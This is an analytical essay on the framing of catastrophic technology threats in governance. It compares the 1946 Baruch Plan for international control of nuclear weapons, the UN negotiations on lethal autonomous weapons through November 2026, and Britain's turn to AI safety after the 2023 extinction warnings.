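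Comparisons between countries can mislead about the effect of framing, because countries also differ in their institutions. During the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, French leaders talked of war far more than Swedish leaders did, and France imposed much stricter rules. Sweden's constitution has no provision for a state of emergency in peacetime, and its expert agencies have unusual independence from ministers. These institutions could account for both the calmer language and the lighter rules. The evidence that framing affected the rules would be stronger if Swedish leaders had begun to talk of war and stricter rules had followed while the institutions and the number of infections stayed the same.

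The explanations can also apply to the same case. A blackout might ensure that a government acts on AI, while the description that prevails in the following weeks determines whether the army or the electricity regulator gets the job.

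## Nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946: a threat to humanity or to the nation

After the United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, hardly anyone doubted that the new weapon was dangerous, but people disagreed about whom it endangered. Many of the scientists who had built it thought it endangered everyone, and wanted to take it away from all governments, including their own. Many generals and politicians feared a Soviet bomb and thought an American one kept the country safe. For about a year, the American government tried to act on both views.

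### From the scientists' warnings to the vote

In 1944, while the bomb was still secret, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiations, because he expected an arms race. By the end of 1945, scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, were campaigning for "international control", in which an international body would regulate nuclear weapons and the materials and research needed to make them. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project Scientists Believed the Way We Get Out Alive* describes a movement that went further and wanted a world state to be the only owner of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think such ideas were considered because the bomb was so spectacular and because a terrible war had just discredited ordinary politics.

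In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed that the United Nations should set up an Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet side insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters, rather than to the General Assembly. *Negotiating International Control*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, treats this change as far more than procedural. The Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, while most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States. Soviet diplomats could therefore already block any plan when they saw the first one six months later.

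The American plan began with a committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department. Its consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They thought that inspectors could not police a world in which each country ran its own nuclear plants, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the raw materials for nuclear fuel and run every plant capable of serving a weapons programme. This would make inspection simpler, because anyone else who ran such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever reason they gave. The Authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system collapsed. The consultants deliberately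 left out punishments because including them might have suggested distrust of the Soviet Union.

President Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies and added punishments. His speech of 14 June 1946, *The Baruch Plan*, is close to a textbook securitising move. He offered the delegates a choice between "World Peace or World Destruction", warned that "to delay may be to die" and presented his plan as the way out. He said that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, so there would be no time for long debate and no country could be allowed to veto punishment.

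Baruch also spoke for his own country. He said that nobody would give up "winning weapons" in return for words alone. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had only once the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. Control would come later, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

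| | Said to be threatened | Source of the threat | Who had to agree | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | Humanity | An arms race between states | American leaders and voters, then other governments | International control or, for some, a world state |
| Acheson–Lilienthal | All nations | Plants and materials in national hands | Truman and Congress, then the Soviet Union | An Authority that owns materials and runs dangerous plants |
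| Baruch | Humanity, and the United States during the transition | The bomb, and states that cheat | The Senate, the commission and the Security Council | The Authority, inspections, and punishment without a veto |
| Gromyko | Humanity | The bomb, which only one country had | The United States and the Security Council | A ban and quick destruction, with the veto kept |

Baruch's speech went down well in public, though Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates in private called the veto clause "unrealistic". Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the clause was pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to fight, whatever the voting rule. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace agreed, and had a more serious complaint about the order of the stages. In his view, the Soviet Union had two things to bargain with: the Americans knew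 neither how far its research had got nor how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch wanted a survey of raw materials first, so the Soviet Union would have to give up its bargaining advantage before the United States decided whether to continue.

Foreign Minister Molotov made a similar charge in October, calling the plan a device to preserve the American monopoly. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that Soviet officials also worried about looking obstructive. A scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin let Molotov propose permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Kihss (1946) reported for the *New York Herald Tribune* that by December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday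 decisions by majority vote, and that the veto over punishment was the only major point still dividing the commission.

On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Baruch won over this audience because the commission decided by majority, but the audience needed to put the plan into effect also included Stalin. The Security Council only asked for a second report, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

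Other dangers had already dropped out of the discussion. The General Assembly had asked the commission to deal with all "major weapons adaptable to mass destruction", but the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) records that it worked only on atomic energy, as the most urgent problem. A treaty on biological weapons came more than twenty years later. None of the proposals centred on the people who lived near test sites. In July 1946, between Gromyko's speech and the vote, the United States exploded two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, after moving the inhabitants to another island.

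### Why great powers put the nation first

Nathan Sears treated 1946 as the first of several failures of macrosecuritisation on behalf of humanity. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, in which he asked why states repeatedly fail to take extraordinary action to protect humankind. Such action depends on whether the great powers accept that humanity must be protected from the technology or that the nation must be protected from a rival who might have it. They may reach agreement when the first view prevails, but the second usually does, because leaders fear the rival more than the technology.

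Sears compared three attempts to get the great powers to act for humanity: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He used three variables to explain which description prevails:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is;
- how much power and interest domestic groups have in persuading the government of one description or the other;
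- what political leaders believe about the threats.

In the pattern he found, macrosecuritisation fails when these conditions favour the national description.

All three variables worked against international control of the bomb in 1946. Power was unstable because the United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was racing to build it. At home, the armed forces opposed international control, while the scientists spent much of their energy on a separate fight in Congress over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. As for beliefs, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, was sure that Soviet industry was too backward to catch up soon, so he saw little reason to give up the American lead.

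The biological weapons case is the most useful of the three for testing the theory, because it ended in a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union were still enemies, but by 1972 their nuclear forces were roughly in balance, which fits the first variable. However, President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969 partly because his advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. The sacrifice was therefore small, which made it easier to act for humanity. Three cases are also too few to separate the effects of three variables, and all of them involve technologies that rivals could use against each other. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, include climate change and find no success there either. They look for the cause in how people think about time, since people who accept a warning of extinction have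 to regard humanity's future as finite.

Truman and Stalin may not have weighed humanity against the nation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears, puts more weight on their doubts about the threat itself. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb called for extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. There was reason to doubt the threat in 1946, when "World Destruction" was still a forecast. The United States had fewer than twenty atomic bombs as late as 1947 and did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1952. By 1959 the danger was much clearer, but there were more than 10,000 warheads, and armies and alliances had come to depend on them. This is an example of what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which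 a technology is easiest to control before anyone can be sure what harm it will do.

### What realists can explain

A realist can explain the plan's failure without any of this. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Evidence from the time supports him. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet government was not interested in the plan and wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

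The United States also had an interest in keeping the bomb. The army was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and many officials thought the bomb compensated for the imbalance. Zaidi and Dafoe add that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed Soviet secrets to an enemy that already had the bomb, a problem that goodwill could not have solved. They call the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each probably have been enough to produce it. These explanations are compatible with Sears's theory, since its first variable is itself about power.

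Realism does not explain as easily why the only country with the bomb would propose to hand its plants to an international body. The historian Shane Maddock has argued that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. He may be right about Baruch, but Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants believed their plan could work. Because the consultants described the danger as a technology that no country could safely keep for itself, a radical proposal got as far as official policy.

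Framing also helps to explain why the two sides spent months arguing about the veto. Once Baruch had described the main danger as a state that cheats, punishment became the test of whether a plan was serious. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he oversold this point to the American public and then had no room to compromise. A different negotiator might have dropped the punishment clause and received a more cordial refusal, but Stalin would in all likelihood still have built his bomb.

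### Who speaks for humanity

Sears wanted the description centred on humanity to prevail. In a 2020 article, he proposed "existential security", a policy framework in which governments would protect humankind from human-made threats to its survival, and argued that thinking in terms of national security could make those threats worse. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) admire his work but think the proposal could give more power to whoever claims to act for humanity.

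Hobson and Corry start with the word "humanity". People who spoke for humanity or civilisation in the past often left out those they regarded as savages, and speaking of one threatened species hides how unequally people cause and suffer extreme dangers. Hobson and Corry then apply Corry's distinction between threats and risks, arguing that emergency powers have no obvious limit if they cover risks as well as threats. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading to worldwide surveillance and policing. They also doubt that a way of thinking built around the state will change character when applied to the planet, and warn that the likely result is "a global security elite" that works within the existing hierarchy of states.

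The Baruch Plan gives this criticism some support. Baruch addressed the "Citizens of the World", but his Authority would have entered Soviet territory while the United States still had its bombs, and most of the governments voting on the plan were closer to Washington than to Moscow. A Soviet official could reasonably have suspected that a speech about mankind served American interests. However, the Authority was also meant to recruit staff from many countries and take over American plants, which is more than most great powers have offered. And the plan's defeat left nuclear weapons to two national security elites, who worked largely in secret and without democratic control. Hobson and Corry identify a real danger, but they do not compare it with the danger of leaving such weapons to rival states.

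### The nuclear comparison in AI governance

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from this history. Hatz sorts them into four areas: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay, applies Sears's theory to American arguments for a race to build advanced AI.

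Much of this work borrows ideas without assuming that AI is like a bomb. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind even with wartime secrecy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side attacks because both would be destroyed, into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power could sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Others draw on nuclear liability law or propose a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues have revived the Acheson–Lilienthal idea of international control.

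Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ, because they provide concepts, show which past mistakes to avoid and make bold proposals respectable. She also counts it as a lesson to find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, so each borrowed policy needs its own defence. Her selection of works also favours the analogy, since she left out those that discuss it without examining a nuclear case or making recommendations for AI.

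AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that matter for anyone who wants a Baruch Plan for AI. Governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI and sell it for thousands of ordinary uses. Hiroshima gave people in 1946 a shared picture of the danger, and AI has no equivalent. Verification is also harder. Some researchers would control advanced chips as governments control uranium, and Mauricio Baker thinks inspectors could verify such controls if they develop the methods in time. But chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. And unlike enriched uranium, a trained model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can be copied by anyone once they are published.

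An extra advantage may also be worth less in nuclear weapons than in AI. A country that can retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe saw no similar limit to the value of better AI. Boudreaux and colleagues, in a work that Hatz reviews, argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from restraint. If a better AI system is always worth having, rivals may never reach that point.

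## Autonomous weapons: a humanitarian problem or a military advantage

Diplomats have spent more than a decade trying to agree on limits for lethal autonomous weapons, one military use of AI. These weapons find and attack targets by themselves once someone has switched them on. For example, a drone might lose its radio link and then pick out a vehicle to hit. The GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group on these weapons, similarly describes them in its *Rolling text* (2025) as weapons that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention.

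In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva credits the report with sharpening the "killer robot" frame, which people had previously mixed up with complaints about remotely piloted drones. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London, and journalists took up the phrase "killer robots". Rosert and Sauer (2020) report in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that governments almost unanimously credit campaigners with bringing the subject to the United Nations.

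Discussions of autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties held three informal meetings before setting up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) in 2016.

### Four descriptions of the weapon

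The governments and campaigners who met in Geneva disagreed about what was wrong with autonomous weapons, and some saw nothing wrong with them.

| Description | Said to be threatened | Rule that follows |
|---|---|---|
| A violation of human dignity | Anyone a machine might kill, including soldiers | Meaningful human control over the use of force |
| A danger to civilians | Civilians in war zones | A ban on weapons that cannot tell civilians from fighters, and limits on the rest |
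| A source of instability | Peace between states | A ban or arms control treaty that includes the major military powers |
| A more precise weapon | Soldiers and civilians, if armies do without it | Voluntary good practice, or no new law |

Human Rights Watch based much of its case on the laws of war, which require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters. A machine that detects a man with a rifle may not be able to distinguish a soldier from a farmer guarding sheep or someone trying to surrender. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the group still warned that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". But Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that under this argument the weapons become acceptable once engineers build one that can make these distinctions. The argument also has little force where there are no civilians.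 Since the 1980s warships have carried guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and few people object to them.

Rosert and Sauer put dignity first in the case against autonomous weapons. On this view, it is wrong to let software decide that someone should die, even if the machine never hits a civilian, because no human has considered that person's life before it ends. The argument covers soldiers too, and better sensors do not weaken it. A sceptic could reply that an artillery crew firing at a map reference does not consider its victims one by one either. Anyone who accepts the dignity argument has to either explain why the crew's decision is enough or object to much of modern warfare.

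Scientists made the argument about instability. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, describes a 2015 open letter in which more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers warned of a "military AI arms race" and called autonomy the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. Of the four descriptions, this argument is the closest to a securitising move. Acting on it would require arms control among the strongest armies, which would be hard to verify because the same drone can be autonomous or remotely piloted depending on its software. The argument also fits the CCW badly, because a cheap and accurate weapon could start an arms race without being cruel or indiscriminate.

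The United States treats autonomy as a possible benefit. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), describes an American working paper of 4 November 2026 in which officials wrote that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. They wanted a non-binding document, which governments could apply without ratification and revise as technology changed. Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons. Autonomy could plausibly reduce the danger to civilians, since a missile that recognises a tank may do less damage than an artillery barrage, but accuracy does not help if the machine has chosen the wrong target.

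### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British non-profit, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase appeals to people who doubt that a simple ban would work. Engineers can add autonomy to almost any weapon. *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, published by the Hamburg institute IFSH, explains that autonomous weapons therefore cannot be banned as a category, unlike earlier weapons. Rosert, of IFSH, and Sauer proposed instead that states be required to keep people in control of selecting and attacking targets, whatever the weapon.

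The phrase is also vague, which made it easier to support. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each computer-suggested target is nominally in control. A stricter version would require the officer to understand how the weapon behaves, to know what it will attack, where and for how long, and to be able to stop it. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has used a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could satisfy that by thinking carefully before the launch, even if the machine then chose the individual targets.

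The expert group tried the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that Australia, Germany, Britain and others supported it, while Austria and Belgium would have preferred the word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the compromise. Russia complained that the term had no general relation to international law and that people could interpret it in different ways.

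In September 2026 the group agreed on a report that included some of the substance. It called on states to:

- use the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the targets, duration, area and scale of each operation;
- make it possible to stop the weapons where feasible;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

The experts also wrote that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected that the experts had mostly restated general principles. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that attack people and on those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had wide support but did not get into the final text.

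The report's definition of autonomous weapons leaves out any attack in which a person chooses the specific target and the moment to strike. It can therefore exclude software that recommends targets to officers, even though armies already use such software and an officer under pressure may approve its suggestions with little thought. Campaigners concentrated on the most alarming case, machines that kill on their own, but most military AI works in other ways.

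### Blinding lasers and landmines

The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. Even so, in 1995 they adopted a protocol, an additional agreement under the convention, that banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before anyone had used them widely. Rosert and Sauer compare that ban, and the later one on anti-personnel landmines, with the campaign against killer robots.

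In the 1970s, diplomats treated blinding lasers as a weapon of the future, less urgent than napalm, which was already burning people. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue again in 1986, and the ICRC joined them in 1989. Advocates of a ban presented blinding as a cruel, untreatable injury and a burden on societies that would have to care for the veterans. Although the laser was unfamiliar, everyone could imagine losing their sight. The protocol was also narrow. Armies gave up only a weapon they had little need for, and kept the lasers they used to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's sensors.

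Campaigners against landmines could introduce politicians to farmers and children who had lost legs years after a war had ended, and the cause of the injuries was obvious. When the CCW's parties failed to agree on a ban in 1996, sympathetic governments moved the negotiations elsewhere and concluded a treaty in 1997. Opponents of cluster munitions also left the CCW after one failed attempt, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* recounts, but the killer robots campaign stayed for two cycles of conferences spanning ten years.

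For most of that time, campaigners against autonomous weapons could not point to injured people or to an object that was clearly the weapon. Rosert and Sauer criticize the campaign for copying earlier ones anyway by arguing that the weapons were indiscriminate and asking for a ban. They advised it to stress dignity, ask for a duty of human control, and press the CCW to decide by majority vote. This is sensible advice for winning over undecided governments, but it is less clear why states that benefit from the consensus rule would give it up.

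The lack of victims may have been temporary. In *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, Løvold (2026) refers to reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Løvold writes for Lex International, which favours a treaty.

### Does opposition depend on the question?

Campaigners also appeal to public opinion. The Martens clause, a passage in the Hague Conventions on the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists, and Human Rights Watch cited it against autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that appeal by surveying 1,000 Americans. The survey asked how they felt about the weapons, without offering arguments, and then asked why. Carpenter found that about 55% were opposed. Opposition was stronger among military personnel, veterans and people with family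 in the armed forces than in the general public, and strongest among active-duty troops.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, suspected that people would answer differently if given a reason to want the weapons. His 2016 article in *Research & Politics* reports two survey experiments, one about developing autonomous weapons and one about using them. Among respondents asked a plain question, 48% were opposed, 38% were in favour and 15% were unsure. Others first read, for example, that foreign countries were developing the weapons or that using them would protect American troops, and both prompts increased support. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was too early to say the weapons violated the public conscience.

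In Duck of Minerva's *how not to measure the public conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that the prompts were one-sided. Horowitz had asked people to assume that the weapons worked and saved soldiers, but never that they malfunctioned or killed civilians. Carpenter added that a conscience holds people back when they have something to gain, and that 50% were still opposed after reading the favourable prompts. It seems odd that this figure is higher than the plain group's 48%, but the two may come from different questions. Horowitz's respondents were also not a representative sample of Americans. Horowitz's reply, *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), called Carpenter's survey "path-breaking" and the starting point for his own article.

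Carpenter is right that one-sided prompts cannot measure what people think before anyone tries to persuade them. But politicians who want autonomous weapons will argue that China or Russia is building them and that American soldiers will die without them, so Horowitz's experiments may be a better guide to how opinion would move in a real debate.

The name "killer robots" may matter less than these arguments. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Carpenter asked Americans which films they had seen and reminded some of them of popular culture before asking about autonomous weapons. People who had watched more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to the weapons. The reminder strengthened that link but had no effect on its own. Fears people already had may also have influenced which films they watched.

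The same caution about wording applies to recent polls. In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported one. A question about giving up a military advantage might have produced a lower figure.

### Geneva, November 2026

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, voted 163 to 5 to call for negotiations on an "instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Nine countries abstained, including China. The vote overstates support for a treaty, since an instrument can also be a set of voluntary guidelines.

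The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. By its midpoint, the campaign Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 countries in favour of a legally binding agreement, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. Delegates had several proposals for the expert group's next steps.

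| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

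*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the delegates reached the final wording. By Thursday evening, the main parts of Schialer's proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. A "framework protocol" appeared on Friday, though few delegates seemed to know what it was. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone.

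The group must write its text by consensus and report to the CCW's annual meeting in 2028, with a recommendation on whether to adopt the text as a binding protocol. This mandate goes a little further than the one from 2023, which only allowed the experts to draft elements of an instrument, but any party can still block the recommendation. The first session starts on 1 March 2027. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a statement quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the parties had not agreed on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

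### Framing or military interest

Autonomous weapons came to be discussed in Geneva because campaigners defined them as a humanitarian problem, before most armies had any, and took them to a body created for such problems. Without the campaigners, governments would probably have left the weapons to defence ministries. The humanitarian frame may also have persuaded some of the 98 countries, although a country with no prospect of building advanced autonomous weapons gives up little by supporting a ban.

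Military interest explains the outcome better than the consensus rule does. The CCW's parties banned blinding lasers under the same rule, but armies had little use for those weapons. Autonomy is much more valuable to them. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links of each other's drones, so drones that can attack without a link give an advantage. Reports of civilian deaths there gave campaigners the kind of evidence they had lacked, but Russia and the United States did not change their positions, at least in the few months before the conference.

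Having an arms industry does not determine a country's interests, though. A CCW (2025) working paper lists France, Germany and Sweden, which all make advanced weapons, among the countries behind a joint statement in favour of moving to negotiations. They may accept the humanitarian argument or expect a treaty to restrain stronger rivals, but their public statements are not enough to tell which.

Because the CCW decides by consensus, opponents could block an agreement. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties that were ready to negotiate, one more than the majority needed to call a separate negotiating conference under the convention's rules. Supporters could also negotiate outside the CCW, as the opponents of landmines did. Either way, a protocol or treaty would bind only the states that joined it. It might still influence others. The United States never joined the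 landmine treaty but used almost no anti-personnel mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. A treaty's effect can fade when security worsens. In 2024 the United States gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and over the next two years Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they feared a Russian attack.

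## Extinction warnings and Britain's AI institute, 2023 to 2026

Campaigners against killer robots had objected to one use of AI, but in 2023 many leading computer scientists and the heads of the companies that build the most capable models warned that AI in general might wipe out humanity. Britain's government was the first to act on the warning, although a few weeks earlier it had treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth.

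### From growth to extinction

On 29 March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set out its policy in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Ministers did not intend to pass new laws at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including fairness and transparency, to the uses of AI in their own sectors rather than regulate the technology itself. In a box about risk assessment, DSIT gave existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) as an example of "high impact but low probability" dangers.

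In late March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT and two weeks after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute used an open letter to ask AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for six months. The British government then promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had obtained Covid vaccines (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy). The taskforce was meant to give Britain its own capabilities in general-purpose AI and to spread the use of safe and reliable models.

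In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. Their joint statement, quoted in the magazine Dazed, listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war.

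Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories at the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the three company heads who had met Sunak, the two most cited computer scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), professors from Chinese universities, specialists in pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. No Meta leader signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said people needed to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb.

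The sentence contains two of the four elements of a frame in Entman's account, a danger and a judgement of how much it matters, but no cause or remedy. That helps to explain why so many people signed it. People who feared terrorists with engineered viruses could sign, as could people who feared AI that escapes human control, supporters of a pause, and chief executives who had no plan to stop. The signatories described a threat to humanity, as in macrosecuritisation, but they named no enemy, set no deadline and wrote of "mitigating" a risk, which is closer to riskification.

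The sentence contained no remedy, so anyone could propose one. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the company heads had argued to Sunak that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June. He also shifted the taskforce's focus towards safety and appointed a new leader, Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur who had signed the letter calling for a pause.

### Bletchley Park and the new institute

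The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Some Conservatives opposed inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without it would mean far less, and a Chinese delegation attended. The European Union and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

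The word "frontier" suited the government because only a handful of companies had enough computing power to train the most capable models. Officials could therefore worry about catastrophe and still leave most businesses alone, as the white paper had promised. Critics replied that rules for frontier models would concentrate power in those few companies and direct attention to speculative dangers.

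Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, challenged the summit's priorities in a speech in London as it opened. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, quotes her question about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs: "is that not existential for her?" Harris asked the same about a pensioner who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. She called the danger to humanity profound, but she wanted governments to act on other harms as well. Wang takes her to be asking "safety for whom?", since a warning on behalf of everyone does not distinguish between people who face very different dangers.

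Harris's examples stretch the word "existential". Losing health cover can kill a person, but the remedy is an appeal or a court case, and neither would help against a model that can design a virus. Harris also had an American programme to promote. President Biden had just signed an executive order on AI that covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as frontier models, and she used the speech to announce an American safety institute.

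Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". The institute would test advanced models, carry out research and share its findings. It would not regulate companies, certify models as safe or decide whether they could be released, and it relied on companies for access to their models.

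The companies were pleased with the arrangement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong", but that this one moved as quickly as a start-up.

### What the sense of crisis changed

In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025) attributes the British shift to ideas about AI. The launch of powerful chatbots in late 2022 and early 2023 produced a sense of crisis, and framing AI as a threat to the interests of all humanity led the government to change its approach. Cheung suggests that the ability to set the agenda on digital technology is becoming a distinct kind of power, one that can improve or worsen the technology's effects.

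The dates partly support this. Sunak's government was in office in both March and June 2023, and no public model clearly stronger than GPT-4 came out in between. The biggest change was in who was warning and how directly they could reach Sunak. But white papers take months to write, and officials may have needed until June to absorb what GPT-4 could do.

Britain also had its own reasons to hold a summit. A House of Lords committee had proposed one on the ethics of AI in 2018. After Britain left the European Union, successive governments wanted to show that it could lead on technology, but they could not match American or Chinese spending on models. The extinction warnings gave them a subject for a summit, though a different one from the Lords' proposal. The committee had been concerned mainly with bias, data protection and the dominance of big technology companies, and had considered the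 real risks of AI "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. A summit on those concerns would probably not have led to an institute that tests whether models can help with biological weapons.

The law changed much less than the language used about AI risks. Shortly before Bletchley, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man" who had told the public about risks that "could end our way of life" and then done nothing binding about them. Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Kyle became the minister responsible, but the promised bill did not appear in the first parliamentary session. He said that the companies he was dealing with outspent the whole British state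 on innovation, and that this called for humility and "statecraft". Ritchie and colleagues, who favour a regulator for advanced AI, suggest that ministers feared losing American investment.

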